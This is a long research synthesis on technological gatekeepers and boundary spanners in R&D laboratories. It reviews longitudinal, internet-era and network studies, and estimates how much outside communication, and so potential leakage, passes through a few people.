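The surveys and project comparisons describe each laboratory at a single point in time, so we can't tell from them whether this year's gatekeepers will still be in that role in five years, or whether a company could create one by giving somebody the job. A few researchers followed the same laboratories for years, and others studied companies that had tried appointing people to such roles.

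### What became of the gatekeepers

About five years after the fifteen-week survey, Katz and Tushman returned to the laboratory to find out what had happened to its project supervisors. The company had since introduced a technical career ladder alongside the management one, and every position on either ladder ranked above project supervisor.

| Position after five years | Supervisors who had been gatekeepers (15) | Other supervisors (43) |
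|---|---|---|
| Higher management | 73% | 37% |
| Technical ladder | 7% | 28% |
| Not promoted | 0% | 16% |
| Left | 20% | 19% |

Gatekeepers were about twice as likely as other supervisors to have moved into higher management, and chance would produce a gap that wide only 2% or 3% of the time. None of the 15 gatekeepers still had the job they held when the survey identified them. Even the one on the technical ladder had first gone into management, and the company moved him to the technical ladder when he proved ineffective as a laboratory manager.

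The company seems to have made managers of people who talked a lot with colleagues, which gatekeepers do by definition. At the time of the survey, the gatekeepers who later became managers averaged 74 conversations a week with people inside the company, and the other supervisors who became managers averaged 71. Supervisors who later moved up the technical ladder had only about 40. Outside contacts probably don't explain the promotions, because the gatekeepers who became managers averaged 4.8 outside conversations a week and the other supervisors who did averaged only 1.5.

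The supervisors who moved up the technical ladder had averaged only 1.4 outside conversations a week. Katz, Tushman and Allen (1990) explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* that companies often use technical promotions to placate competent people who lack the diplomatic skills or ability to manage. A senior technical title may therefore be a poor guide to who talks to outsiders.

Katz and Tushman didn't repeat the communication survey, so we don't know whether the new managers were still gatekeepers. There is some reason to doubt it, since the slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe gatekeepers as rare at higher levels of management. *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Boundary Spanning and Project Supervision* (Katz and Tushman, 1982) also warns that promoted gatekeepers may lose their ability to pass information on if they grow too distant from the technical staff.

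Promotion could end someone's usefulness as a gatekeeper without making them any less able to leak. A gatekeeper who was promoted to run one of the laboratory's departments would have been responsible for about nine projects instead of one. Suppose Ruth gets a job like that. She hears less about how each seal test went, and Daniel may stop bringing her his problems. But she now knows which products the company plans to build and which approaches it has given up on, and she can still call the chemist.

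### Who left

Three of the 15 gatekeepers left within five years, about the same proportion as among the other supervisors. This is some evidence against the common worry that people with strong outside ties tend to be less loyal to their employers. Katz and colleagues describe a version of this argument about specialists who care most about their standing among outside peers, though they also cite research that questions how widely it applies. If it applied strongly to gatekeepers, we would expect more of them to have left. But with only 15 gatekeepers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

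Ordinary project members left more often. Katz and Tushman's 1982 paper reports that 31% of them left over the same five years, not counting retirements. About 60 project members left, compared with 11 supervisors, three of whom were gatekeepers. A few of the 60 may also have been gatekeepers, since five of the laboratory's gatekeepers supervised nobody. But unless gatekeepers took far more knowledge with them than anyone else did, most of the knowledge that left the laboratory this way went with people who weren't gatekeepers.

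Gatekeepers may have reduced these departures. Among engineers under 30, 11 of the 13 who worked for a gatekeeping supervisor were still there five years later, compared with 25 of the 49 who didn't. There was almost no difference among engineers over 35.

Gatekeepers who were bosses may have kept young engineers mainly by talking with them more, and their outside information may have had little to do with it. Where the gatekeeper was a colleague instead of the boss, young engineers left about as often as on projects with no gatekeeper. Those who stayed had talked more with their project and department supervisors, and once Katz and Tushman took this into account, having a gatekeeper as a boss made no further difference. They suggest that any supervisor could keep young engineers this way, and that gatekeepers are just more likely to do it.

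They also acknowledge that nobody assigned engineers to supervisors at random, so gatekeepers may have attracted people who would have stayed anyway. The group was also small, at 13 engineers. Still, a supervisor whose many outside contacts look like a risk might also be why some junior staff haven't taken their knowledge to another company.

### Gatekeepers through reorganizations

Nearly all of Katz and Tushman's gatekeepers changed jobs through promotion, whereas Robert Taylor studied gatekeepers during reorganizations. *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development* (Taylor, 1977) followed 184 engineers in a high-technology laboratory for five years, while the laboratory changed its structure, gave engineers new technical assignments, and moved people between groups. The surveys still gave consistent results about who the gatekeepers were. *The impact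 of organizational change on the technological gatekeeper role* (Taylor, 1986) reports the same result over seven years in a military engineering laboratory. The two articles may describe the same laboratory, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

In a communication survey, one busy week with a vendor could make someone look like a gatekeeper. If most people got onto the list that way, the names would change from one survey to the next. Taylor's results suggest that the surveys measured something lasting about these people.

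The conversations themselves are less stable. *A longitudinal study of communication in research* (Taylor and Utterback, 1975) examined three groups in an R&D laboratory that had new technical assignments or had come under different administrative control. Engineers whose administration had changed generally kept talking to the same people at first, but eighteen months later they got technical information mostly from others in their own group. Groups with new technical assignments communicated less than groups that had stayed the same.

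These results are compatible if the same people remain gatekeepers while the colleagues they serve change. Suppose the company moves Ruth from pumps to heart monitors. For the first few months she still has coffee with Daniel and hears about his seals. A year and a half later she mostly talks to the monitor engineers, who have started bringing her their problems, but she still remembers what she knew about pumps. A company that often moves its gatekeepers may end up with a few people who know a lot about several products and have many outside contacts.

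Taylor's results are harder to reconcile with those from Katz and Tushman's laboratory, where every gatekeeping supervisor had been promoted or had left within five years. Growth may explain the difference, since that laboratory nearly doubled in size during those years and must have needed many new managers. If promotion usually ends the role, gatekeepers should last longer in a laboratory that keeps them in their current jobs, and a fast-growing laboratory should repeatedly have to identify its new gatekeepers.

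### Hiring as a separate route

Lee and Allen say that a laboratory can keep up with outside developments by hiring, as well as by reading and talking with people elsewhere. They write that recruits bring "much that might be regarded as proprietary information".

Hiring can leak information that conversation would not. A conversation gives away something useful only if the speaker mentions the right thing and the listener sees why it matters. Suppose instead that Daniel goes to work for a rival pump maker. He has hardly any outside contacts, so no survey would have marked him as a risk. But when his new colleagues complain about a motor that seems to weaken with age, he knows what to check. Over the following months he can also supply details that would never come up at lunch, such as which rubbers failed and how long to soak them before measuring. Once he has learned his new employer's shorthand,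 he can explain all this in terms his colleagues understand, so communication impedance no longer gives his old company much protection.

People change employers often enough for this to matter. About 70% of the 68 newcomers in Lee and Allen's study had worked elsewhere first, and on average the newcomers had graduated more than eight years earlier. So the laboratory had hired about 48 experienced people in two years, or roughly one every two weeks. Lee and Allen don't report where these people had worked, and many may have known nothing that a former employer would have wanted to keep secret.

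The laboratory wasn't unusual in this respect. Lee and Allen cite an estimate, which Allen thought was too low, that 12.1% of engineers changed employers each year. They also mention that executives at several fast-growing electronics and computer companies had reported net growth of more than 30% a year in their technical staff.

A recruit's knowledge isn't useful to the new employer right away. Lee and Allen cite a 1971 MIT dissertation by Peter Gerstberger, who found that new technical employees took about two years to join the internal communication network. Until then they had fewer contacts than their colleagues and tended to talk to one another. Lee and Allen also cite a 1966 book by Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews, who found that people were most creative in their first three years with an organization but weren't most useful overall until at least the fourth or fifth.

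In Lee and Allen's own data, newcomers' ties inside the company were weakest in development work where technology or markets were changing quickly. New engineers there had only a sixth as many conversations with other departments as their longer-serving colleagues. Yet newcomers to development as a whole reported about twice as many contacts with outside professionals as longer-serving staff did, although the numbers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Many of these newcomers, like Priya in the earlier example, had plenty of outside contacts and few colleagues to tell.

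The delay gives a former employer some protection, because a secret may be out of date by the time the person who knows it has settled in elsewhere. This protection is probably weaker in research, where Lee and Allen argue that newcomers face few language barriers. An algorithmic insight that specialists at any AI lab would recognize is closer to research of this kind than to Daniel's seals, and a researcher who moved to a competitor might be able to explain it in the first week.

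### Appointing people to the role

By 1981, according to Katz and Tushman, a number of R&D laboratories had set up formal gatekeeper programs. Katz and Tushman thought that companies could support gatekeepers but couldn't create them by order, and the same view appears in the MIT slides. One reason is that people usually either have an interest in outside technology or don't, and an employer can't do much to change that. Another is that engineers have to feel safe bringing a gatekeeper their problems and mistakes, and a formal program could discourage those conversations by making them feel judged.

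They were more hopeful about the internal half of the role. Gatekeepers would keep up their outside contacts anyway, but a company could make gatekeepers easier for colleagues to reach, for example by seating them near the other engineers. Building enough internal contacts would still take time.

Nochur and Allen (1992), in *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?*, studied a major company's attempt to appoint gatekeepers. The company had assigned technical professionals to bring technology from its corporate research center into its operating units. These people had more contact with the center than their colleagues did and were more likely to adopt its technology themselves, but they weren't effective at passing it on to the rest of the technical staff. Nochur and Allen judged the attempt only partially successful.

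The company got the external half of the role but not the internal half, even though Katz and Tushman had expected the internal half to be easier to influence. The two findings may both be right, because Katz and Tushman were thinking of people whom colleagues already consulted. A desk in the right place might help such a person a lot, but it would do less for someone whom colleagues had never had a reason to ask. The appointment may also not have created even the external half, since a company would naturally choose people who already knew the research center well.

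The research center belonged to the same company, so this isn't direct evidence about contact with outsiders. But if appointments to deal with other organizations work the same way, they would produce external stars instead of gatekeepers. The company would then be giving people like Priya an official reason to talk to outsiders.

A study outside R&D shows that appointments can succeed. In *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, Levina and Vaast compared two long field studies of people whom managers had named as boundary spanners. One was at a French insurance company with about 4,000 employees, where headquarters and the local sales teams didn't understand each other well. For example, the marketing department made promotional posters that the sales agents found too abstract to persuade clients, so the agents made their own.

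The general manager asked a man whom Levina and Vaast call Dominique to build an internal website that would bring the two sides together. Dominique had spent twenty years as a sales agent and team manager before moving to the computing department at headquarters. He designed the site in six months without consulting any of the sales teams, and for the next six months they used it almost only to report their sales.

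Dominique then visited about 40 sales teams to show them the site and ask what was wrong with it. The agents talked freely because they remembered him as a successful salesman and thought of him as one of their own. They told him the site didn't answer their everyday questions, so he added a page where they could ask headquarters questions and get short answers within 24 hours. He also asked former colleagues to share their best sales methods, and put their pictures on the home page when they did. Other agents had been reluctant to give away what made them competitive, but they gradually began to contribute.

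Dominique's title and background never changed, but he succeeded only after he began using his old relationships. The appointment gave him time and authority, and he already had the sales agents' trust. Someone who had spent those twenty years at headquarters could have visited the same 40 teams and learned much less.

The other field study followed a consulting firm as it built an information system for a client. The researcher who observed it initially concluded that naming people as boundary spanners had only created obstacles. Levina and Vaast argue from the two cases that a boundary spanner has to take some part in the work of both groups, and that both groups have to accept this as legitimate. Neither case involved an R&D laboratory, and two cases can't show how often appointments work. But their explanation fits Nochur and Allen's result well, since a company that orders someone to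 visit a research center can't make the other engineers trust that person's advice.

Abolishing the role by order would probably be just as hard, although none of these studies followed a company that tried. Ruth's company could stop sending her to conferences, but she would still know the chemist, and Taylor's results suggest that moving her to another group wouldn't stop her from being a gatekeeper for long. An order could do more damage to the internal half of the role. If Daniel thought managers were tracking who talked to Ruth, he might stop telling her about his failed tests. She would then gradually have less to give away, but she also wouldn't know whom to tell the next time a chemist mentioned something about rubber.

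## Case studies and surveys since the internet

The engineers Allen studied learned about outside technology from journals, phone calls, visits and conferences, all of which took time. That may be one reason so few people kept up. Search engines give every engineer quick access to outside information, so they might have made gatekeepers unnecessary. Whelan and colleagues started from roughly this idea when they studied the Irish R&D group of an American medical device company in early 2008.

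The group's 76 members worked in four specialist teams on products such as stents, small mesh tubes that hold an artery open, and the catheters that put them in place. Seventy answered the survey, which covered their weekly technical contacts with colleagues and how often they consulted outside people, publications and the internet. The researchers counted only the links that both colleagues reported. These made up 64% of all reported links, compared with 68% in Katz and Tushman's laboratory.

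The top-fifth rule then produced 4 gatekeepers, 10 external stars, 10 internal stars and 46 others. Only 4 of the 14 heaviest users of outside sources were also among the 14 people with the most inside contacts, barely more than chance would produce. By contrast, Whelan and colleagues say that in Allen's early studies internal stars were almost always external stars too.

*Web-enabled Boundary Spanners and Their Role in the Knowledge Flow Network* (Whelan, Donnellan and colleagues, 2009) reports that 9 of the 14 heaviest users of outside sources had fewer confirmed weekly contacts inside the group than the average member, who had 4.3. Four of the 14 were gatekeepers, who by definition had many inside contacts, so the nine must all be among the other ten, the external stars. Most people outside the top fifth for inside contacts would fall below the average anyway, so this is weak evidence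 that the external stars were isolated.

*Analyzing R&D Knowledge Flows In The Flat World* (Whelan, Donnellan and Golden, 2009) reports nearly the same survey, run a few months earlier at a smaller Irish firm that designs medical devices for other companies. Of the 42 people in its R&D group, 38 answered and two were gatekeepers. The table shows how many people used each source at least once a day. Here the external stars include the gatekeepers.

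| Source used daily | External stars, larger group (14 people) | External stars, smaller group (9 people) | Everyone else, smaller group (29 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 79% | 89% | 10% |
| Outside contacts | 21% | 67% | 3% |
| Academic publications | 29% | 22% | 0% |

The web ranked first in both groups, but the external stars in the smaller group were about three times as likely to talk to an outsider every day. This may be because their firm had to show clients that it knew the latest technology. When its engineers named important outside contacts, most named someone at a supplier.

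Even in the larger group, the external stars outside the 21% may still have talked to outsiders often. Daily contact is a demanding standard, given that the average professional in Lee and Allen's laboratory had only 2.2 outside conversations a week. An engineer who calls a supplier every Monday and Thursday wouldn't appear in that row of the table, but has many chances to leak something.

### The toothpaste tube

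Whelan and colleagues interviewed 11 members of the larger group to find out how information got from the people who found it to the people who used it. They concluded that the gatekeeper's job had been split between one person who finds outside information and another who translates and spreads it.

The finders tended to know one field deeply. Both external stars in the interviews had finished PhDs within the previous two years, one in chemistry and one in materials science. One of them said it took a long time to work out which of her online finds were useful, and she still had her ordinary work to do. When she found something she couldn't use, she usually told a well-connected colleague, who knew what everyone was working on and could see whether anybody wanted it.

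Internal stars like this colleague knew a little about many fields and a lot about other people's projects. They emailed new information to the people who might use it, with two or three sentences on why it was relevant. Those sentences mattered because many engineers had set their email to show only the first few lines of a message, and they deleted anything that didn't look interesting. Anyone interested came to discuss it in person.

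An internal star whom the researchers call Chris described one case. A colleague had heard that toothpaste makers were starting to use a new disposable plastic for their containers, and thought it might make the company's catheters more flexible. The group built numerous prototypes, but none worked well enough. Someone then asked Chris for advice. He noticed that a technician had made one prototype with an unusual technique, and suggested trying it on a different problem, crimping stents (squeezing them tightly onto the device that carries them through the artery). The group never got the plastic to work, but the technique worked for crimping, and they applied for a patent.

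The outside information was useful only because it led the group to try something new. The valuable part came from inside the company, and Chris recognized it because he knew what other teams needed. He had very little exposure to outside sources, so he was far from being a gatekeeper. Yet he knew about a patentable technique before the company had protected it and could have revealed it in one conversation.

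Some information doesn't need a translator. A team at the smaller firm was stuck on the design of a catheter handle, so they typed a few words from the idea into Google Images. One picture showed a ballpoint pen with the mechanism they wanted, and they used a similar design without needing anyone to explain the pen. Communication impedance is low when the answer is a picture and the people searching already know what problem they have.

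### Whether the finders hand information over

Harada had already found a similar separation in 2003 at a Japanese machine-tool firm, where the people with the most outside connections were mostly not the ones with the most inside connections. Harada inferred that these external stars passed information to the internal stars, who passed it to everyone else. Whelan and colleagues objected that communication statistics can suggest this sequence but can't show that it happens. People who talk every week may be discussing something else, such as test equipment.

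The same objection applies to their own network diagrams. In the larger group, they point to an external star with few inside contacts, one of whom was an internal star linked to six other people. We would expect this pattern if the first person passed discoveries to the second, but also if the second were helping the first with a faulty prototype.

The interviews are better evidence. An internal star at the smaller firm remembered that a colleague had sent him a video about solid modeling that morning, and that he had forwarded it to someone who did that kind of work. This and the toothpaste case show that handovers occur, but 21 interviews across the two firms can't show how much outside information travels this way. The external stars at the smaller firm said they looked for information mainly for their own use, so they may never have passed much of it on.

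Rank could account for some of the handovers. Whelan and colleagues report that younger members of the larger group usually asked an internal star to send outside information round, because they thought colleagues wouldn't accept it from them. Chris also believed that people consulted him partly because of the reporting structure. If so, a junior engineer who could explain a discovery well would seem to be good only at finding things.

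Length of service may matter too. If the two external stars with recent PhDs were also new to the company, they may not have had time to build inside contacts, which Lee and Allen cited evidence takes about two years. A survey in 2011 might have found that both stars had become gatekeepers.

Ettlie and colleagues found that rank had become less important in a role related to gatekeeping, that of supplying successful ideas for new products and services. They used data from three studies conducted over 15 years. First-line supervisors had traditionally been the main source of these ideas in applied R&D. By the end of the period, middle managers and vice-presidents of R&D shared the role with engineers and other staff, especially in small and medium-sized companies.

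The finding about vice-presidents seems to conflict with the slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, which describe gatekeepers as rare at higher levels of management. But someone can supply a successful product idea without talking often to engineers or outsiders, so the two claims may concern different people. The finding about engineers fits the Irish results better, since two of the three gatekeepers whom Whelan and colleagues interviewed were engineers, the third was a senior engineer, and none headed a team.

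### Whether the role split

Whelan and colleagues attribute the division of labor to the internet. They argue that outside information was scarce enough in Allen's time for one person to find it, translate it and pass it on, but that there is now so much that sorting through it is a specialist's job. This is plausible, and the case of the external star who had no time to spread her discoveries supports it. But they surveyed the group only once, so they inferred the change by comparing the group with Allen's laboratories.

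Katz and Tushman's laboratory had 20 gatekeepers among 345 professionals in the 1970s, and the Irish group had four among 70. Both shares are just under 6%, so gatekeepers were apparently about as rare in at least one laboratory before the web existed. The comparison is rough, because Katz and Tushman ranked inside contact within each department and left out technicians. They knew of people with many outside contacts and few inside ones, so external stars of this kind also predate the web.

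The separation probably looked sharper because of how the Irish surveys measured outside contact. They combined personal contacts, publications and the internet, and the internet was by far the most common daily source. An engineer could therefore become an external star by searching the internet a lot, just as Omar became a gatekeeper in the earlier example by reading 14 articles. At the smaller firm, the two gatekeepers slightly preferred talking to outsiders and phoned their contacts regularly, while the external stars preferred the web for finding out what was new. A ranking based only on conversations might have put more of the same people in both top groups.

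But counting reading can't be the whole explanation. Allen's high communicators read more journals than their colleagues in nearly every laboratory he compared, so even a ranking by reading would have tended to favor people with many inside contacts in his data. Web searching may be different because it requires less standing in the field, or because it takes up time people would otherwise spend with colleagues.

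The division of labor was probably real but not new, and it probably applied more to reading than to talking. This makes the Irish counts a poor guide to leaks. They show that the people who find the most outside information often have few inside contacts, but not whether the same is true of the people who talk most to outsiders.

### Finding an idea and seeing it through

In *One foot in, one foot out*, Dahlander, O'Mahony and Gann (2016) surveyed elite boundary spanners at IBM and matched their answers to their complete patent records. People who gave more of their attention to colleagues inside the company were more innovative, which surprised the researchers. A wide range of outside sources helped only those who also gave those sources a lot of attention.

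Dahlander and colleagues call the two successful types "locals" and "cosmopolitans". An engineer who collects contacts at conferences but never follows up would be neither. Patents are a narrow measure of innovation because they exclude good ideas that the company keeps secret, but they don't depend on how the experts rate themselves.

The IBM experts most often networked with customers and users, followed by business partners that weren't direct competitors. Many also networked with people from competing firms, according to ESMT Berlin's *A study shows how to find new ideas inside and outside*. This is more relevant to leaks than the patent results. Some of the company's best-connected technical people talked to its rivals as an ordinary part of keeping up with their field, although this doesn't show what they revealed.

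In *Making a marriage of materials* (2017), Ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter interviewed and surveyed R&D scientists and engineers about their efforts to find outside knowledge, help the company understand it, and promote its use. Two combinations of these efforts were associated with better innovation performance. "Gatekeepers" searched for knowledge and helped others understand it, a definition based on what people do rather than how many contacts they have. "Shepherds" helped others understand the knowledge and then promoted its use. Chris was closer to a shepherd, since he brought in little from outside but found a use for the technique and helped develop it.

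In both combinations, the person who does the explaining also does something else. Ter Wal warns that a company will most likely lose information if scouts only introduce it and then move on. This casts doubt on the idea that external stars can simply pass information to internal stars. The toothpaste story ended well, but interviewees are more likely to remember a discovery that led to a patent than an email that nobody answered. Whelan and colleagues left open whether dividing the work improves performance.

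A company with a separate scouting unit also found that passing information along wasn't enough. Monteiro and Birkinshaw (2016), in *The External Knowledge Sourcing Process in Multinational Corporations*, followed the unit for seven years. At first it sent what it found back to the rest of the company. Over time its staff did more to translate the information, match outside firms with the right people inside, and adapt ideas to the company's needs. To do this they would have had to learn a good deal about what those people were working on. A scouting unit may therefore have more inside information to give away as it gets better at its job.

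### Outside one week, inside the next

All but one of these studies describe how people divided their attention at a single time or over a single period. Zobel, Falcke and Comello (2023), in *A Temporal Perspective on Boundary Spanning*, asked whether the timing of people's outside and internal contacts matters. They followed a six-month program in which 10 energy utilities and 15 startups sent people to learn from one another. The participants spent four separate weeks together and the rest at their own firms. After each shared week and each period back at their firms, they reported which outside firms and internal departments they had dealt with intensively, and how much outside knowledge they had passed to their own firm. The analysis covers 76 people, who answered five of the eight surveys on average.

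The researchers measured how strongly each person switched between outside firms and internal departments. Suppose Ruth deals intensively with four outside firms and one internal department during a shared week, then with one outside firm and four departments at home. The difference between outside and inside goes from +3 to −3, a change of 6, and dividing by her five contacts gives a score of 1.2. Elena deals with three outside firms and two departments during the shared week, then with two firms and three departments at home. Her difference goes from +1 to −1, so her score is 0.4. Both women average 2.5 outside firms and 2.5 departments over the two periods.

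Overall, people reported passing on somewhat less knowledge in periods when they had switched more, but chance would produce a link that strong about 11% of the time. The link was more negative when people dealt mainly with the other type of organization, as when someone from a startup spent most of the time with utilities. It also grew more negative later in the program, as conversations moved from introductions to technical details. Chance would produce each of these results less than 1% of the time. A weaker result of the same kind, for knowledge outside a person's own specialty, was no longer significant when Zobel and colleagues tested all three conditions together.

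The head of one startup described how switching can go wrong. Someone develops an idea with outside partners, brings it back to colleagues a few weeks later, and they object. The idea then has to change, and the discussion with the partners starts over. Someone who had been talking to both sides throughout would have heard the objections earlier.

This supports the old picture of a gatekeeper who knows both sides well, at least when the two sides have trouble understanding each other. It is weaker evidence against dividing the work between two people, which the study didn't test. The participants also judged for themselves how much knowledge they had passed on, and they may have switched more when there was less worth passing on.

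The program also shows that useful contact tends to go both ways. A manager at one utility valued it because "you can test, you can benchmark, you can share". The firms had joined to exchange knowledge, so this wasn't leakage. But if the best way to bring in complicated knowledge is to talk to colleagues and outsiders in the same week, the people who do it best will also have fresh knowledge of their colleagues' problems when they talk to outsiders.

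### Asking questions online

A laboratory whose engineers search the web more and talk less might leak less, but using the web can also mean posting on it. The survey at the smaller firm counted discussion forums, wikis and blogs as part of the web, and some engineers named online groups on product design as important sources. Asking a question in such a group reveals something about the problem to everyone who reads it.

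This may matter more in software than in medical devices. Whelan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Assimakopoulos and Yan, who found that online forums helped software engineers exchange technical knowledge across organizations and thought this might reduce the need for gatekeepers. Forums might also reduce the value of watching gatekeepers, because an engineer with no outside friends can still post a detailed question.

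AI assistants could extend this change from finding information to translating it. The Irish surveys date from 2007 and 2008, when an engineer could search for a paper on rubber but still needed someone like Ruth to work out what it meant for a pump. An AI assistant might make that connection, but Daniel would first have to tell it about the drift, the seals and the tests that had failed. Whether this counts as a leak would depend on who ran the assistant and what they could do with his questions. Either way, he could send a detailed account of the problem outside the company and still have no outside contacts to report on a survey.

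## How much passes through a few people

The published communication surveys don't report what share of a laboratory's conversations with outsiders its gatekeepers held, but they include enough numbers for rough estimates. These estimates rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the survey data.

### How many gatekeepers chance would produce

The top-fifth rule would label about 4% of a laboratory's staff gatekeepers by chance alone, so the share must be clearly higher than 4% before we can conclude that the same people tend to talk a lot both inside and outside the laboratory.

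Whelan and colleagues ranked 70 people in the Irish R&D group by inside contact and by outside sources, so the top fifth of each ranking had 14 people. If the 14 on the outside list had been chosen at random, on average 2.8 of them (14 × 14 / 70) would also have been on the inside list. The researchers found four people on both lists, and a random draw would produce four or more about 29% of the time.

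The same calculation for the American laboratory with 345 professionals gives 69 people on each list and an expected 13.8 gatekeepers by chance. Katz and Tushman found gatekeepers on 20 projects. They also report that 15 gatekeepers were supervisors, 75% of the total, which implies 20 gatekeepers in all.

| Laboratory | People in each top fifth | Gatekeepers expected by chance | Gatekeepers found | Probability of at least that many by chance |
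|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish R&D group (70 people) | 14 | 2.8 | 4 | 29% |
| American laboratory (345 people) | 69 | 13.8 | 20 | 3% |

In both places, about 29% of the people with the most inside contact were also in the top group for outside contact, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The American result is stronger evidence only because it involves more people. It suggests a real but weak tendency for the same people to have both kinds of contact, since chance alone would have produced most of the 20 gatekeepers.

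Errors in the survey could have pushed the American figure either way. A typical engineer recorded only four or five outside conversations during the survey, so chance would have kept some people with many outside contacts off the list, hiding part of the overlap. But people who filled in their forms conscientiously would have scored higher on both counts, which would exaggerate the overlap.

Allen's early laboratories seem to have been very different. According to Whelan and colleagues, almost 20% of the staff there were gatekeepers. That is close to complete overlap, the most the rule allows. At that rate, the American laboratory would have had nearly 69 gatekeepers.

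The MIT course slides give some reason to doubt that such a complete overlap was typical. In a laboratory of 30 people, chance would put at least five of the six biggest inside talkers among the six people with the most outside contacts only about once in 4,000 tries. But only one of the seven laboratories on the slides had a gap in outside contact so large that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000. The figure of almost 20% may come from counting reading as outside contact, as Allen and Cohen did.

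### The gatekeepers' share of outside conversations

Lee and Allen found that the 345 professionals in the American laboratory averaged 2.2 conversations a week with outsiders, or about 759 in total. The gatekeeping supervisors who later became managers averaged 4.8. If all 20 gatekeepers averaged that many, they had 96 of the 759 conversations, or 13%, while making up 6% of the professionals.

This estimate combines figures that aren't fully comparable. The 4.8 is an average for 11 gatekeepers, and the other nine may have talked more or less. The 2.2 comes from the 243 people who returned a second questionnaire. The two papers also seem to count conversations differently. Katz and Tushman's other promoted supervisors averaged about 1.5 outside conversations a week, well below Lee and Allen's average for the whole staff, although we would expect supervisors to have more. Lee and Allen left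 out administrative conversations and adjusted for missing forms, which may explain some of the difference.

If everyone except the gatekeepers averaged 1.5 instead, the gatekeepers' share would rise to 16%. Either way, people who weren't gatekeepers had more than four-fifths of the laboratory's outside conversations.

But the rest of the staff didn't share those conversations equally. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average, was 2.3 for longer-serving professionals and 3.1 for newcomers. Both are at least as large as the average, so many people must have had very little outside contact and a few must have had a lot. Under an exponential distribution, a simple curve with this property, the top fraction *p* of people has a share of *p* × (1 + ln(1/*p*)) of the total, so the top fifth would have about 52% of all outside conversations.

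| Group | People | Share of staff | Estimated outside conversations a week | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | 20 | 6% | 96 | 13% |
| Other external stars | 49 | 14% | About 300 | About 40% |
| Everyone else | 276 | 80% | About 360 | About 48% |

On these assumptions, outside contact was fairly concentrated, but mostly in people who weren't gatekeepers. External stars like Priya, who talked a lot with outsiders but less with colleagues, had about three times as many outside conversations as the gatekeepers. The true distribution may not be exponential, and some of the spread comes from which days the researchers happened to sample. Still, the gatekeepers' share would have to be several times the estimate for them to have had most of the conversations.

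Averages can also hide extreme individuals. Lee and Allen report that newcomers attended an average of 2.3 conferences a year, with a standard deviation of 6.55. With 68 people, those figures are possible only if at least one person reported 20 or more conferences a year, about an eighth of the group's total. If that answer was accurate, that person had about as many chances to talk at conferences as nine average newcomers. But the answer may be a mistake on a form, or the person may have travelled constantly in a previous job, since the question covered the past two years and some newcomers had spent part of that time elsewhere.

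### Why conversations are a poor measure of knowledge

The gatekeepers could have brought in most of the useful information even if they had only 13% of the conversations. In the invented survey of Ruth's company, she had 8 of the engineers' 38 conversations with outsiders, or 21%. She could still have brought in all the useful information if her lunch with the chemist was the only conversation that led to a design change and the other 37 were about routine matters such as delivery dates.

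Interpreting outside information may fall to fewer people than general discussion does. Whelan and colleagues found that members of the Irish group went to many different colleagues for help solving problems, but to only a few to find out what a piece of outside information meant for the group's work.

Gatekeepers also have more conversations inside the organization, which adds to the inequality. In Katz and Tushman's follow-up, gatekeepers who became managers had averaged 4.8 outside conversations a week and 74 inside the company, compared with 1.4 and 40 for supervisors who moved up the technical ladder. Anything a person hears outside can come up in any later conversation inside, so multiplying the two counts gives a crude measure of the chances to pass something on. The product is about 355 for the gatekeepers and 56 for the technical supervisors, a ratio of more than six to one.

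Gatekeepers' inside contacts also give them more to disclose, so their share of the information that leaves a laboratory could be well above their share of its outside conversations. But this depends on whether they hear things worth revealing, since twenty conversations about test schedules give a person less to leak than one about why a method works.

A company could count emails instead of relying on people's memories. In the Irish group, though, emails would have shown only the beginning of most exchanges, because people found technical discussion by email cumbersome and met in person instead. One well-connected engineer told Whelan and colleagues that people understand something new only if they can ask questions and get answers immediately. Group members often flew to the company's American site for the same reason.

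An email log could therefore record that an internal star sent a link to ten people but miss that two of them came to his desk and one left with a solution. It would also count a message nobody opened the same as one that changed a design.

### What collaborators lose when a scientist dies

Another way to measure how much depends on one person is to see how other people's work changes after that person leaves or dies. Ordinary departures are hard to interpret because a scientist may leave a group that was already declining. Sudden deaths are more informative because they are usually unrelated to how well colleagues' research was going.

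*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used a sample of 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. The researchers identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. These 112 had written papers with 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools. The researchers compared the published output of those co-authors with that of similar people whose elite co-authors had not died, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

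After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by about 8%. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%, so the loss went beyond the end of joint projects. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors take time to use up the star's last ideas, and that some may not feel the loss until they next apply for a grant.

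Each star had about 47 such co-authors, so a 5% loss for each of them adds up to the output of two or three average co-authors, in addition to the star's own work. That is a lot to depend on one person, but a typical co-author kept about 95% of their independent output, so even people who had worked with one of the most accomplished scientists in their field got most of what they needed elsewhere.

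The elite scientists, who made up 5% of the profession, had co-authored papers with 65% of it. Most of the others were clinicians who held faculty posts but didn't publish regularly. In a network drawn from these papers, the elite would look like hubs through which almost everything could pass.

But many of the links were weak or old. At least half of the 5,064 co-authors the researchers could match with a comparison scientist had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was more than nine years old when the star died. Co-authorship records also don't show whether two people still talk, and they leave out colleagues who talked regularly but never published together.

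### Shared ideas and central positions

Azoulay and colleagues tried to find out what the co-authors had lost. The quarter whose research topics overlapped most with the star's had a drop of about 17%, compared with about 6% for everyone else, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People who had worked at the same institution as the star lost no more than people elsewhere, though an institution may have compensated its own staff. Co-authors lost almost nothing if every paper they shared with the star listed both of them in the middle of the authors, a sign of little direct contact.

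The researchers also tested whether stars mattered because they controlled access to money, editors or other scientists. They called this gatekeeping, using the word in its everyday sense. They found no significant extra loss when the star had ties to the panels that award government grants, or when the co-author was a former trainee.

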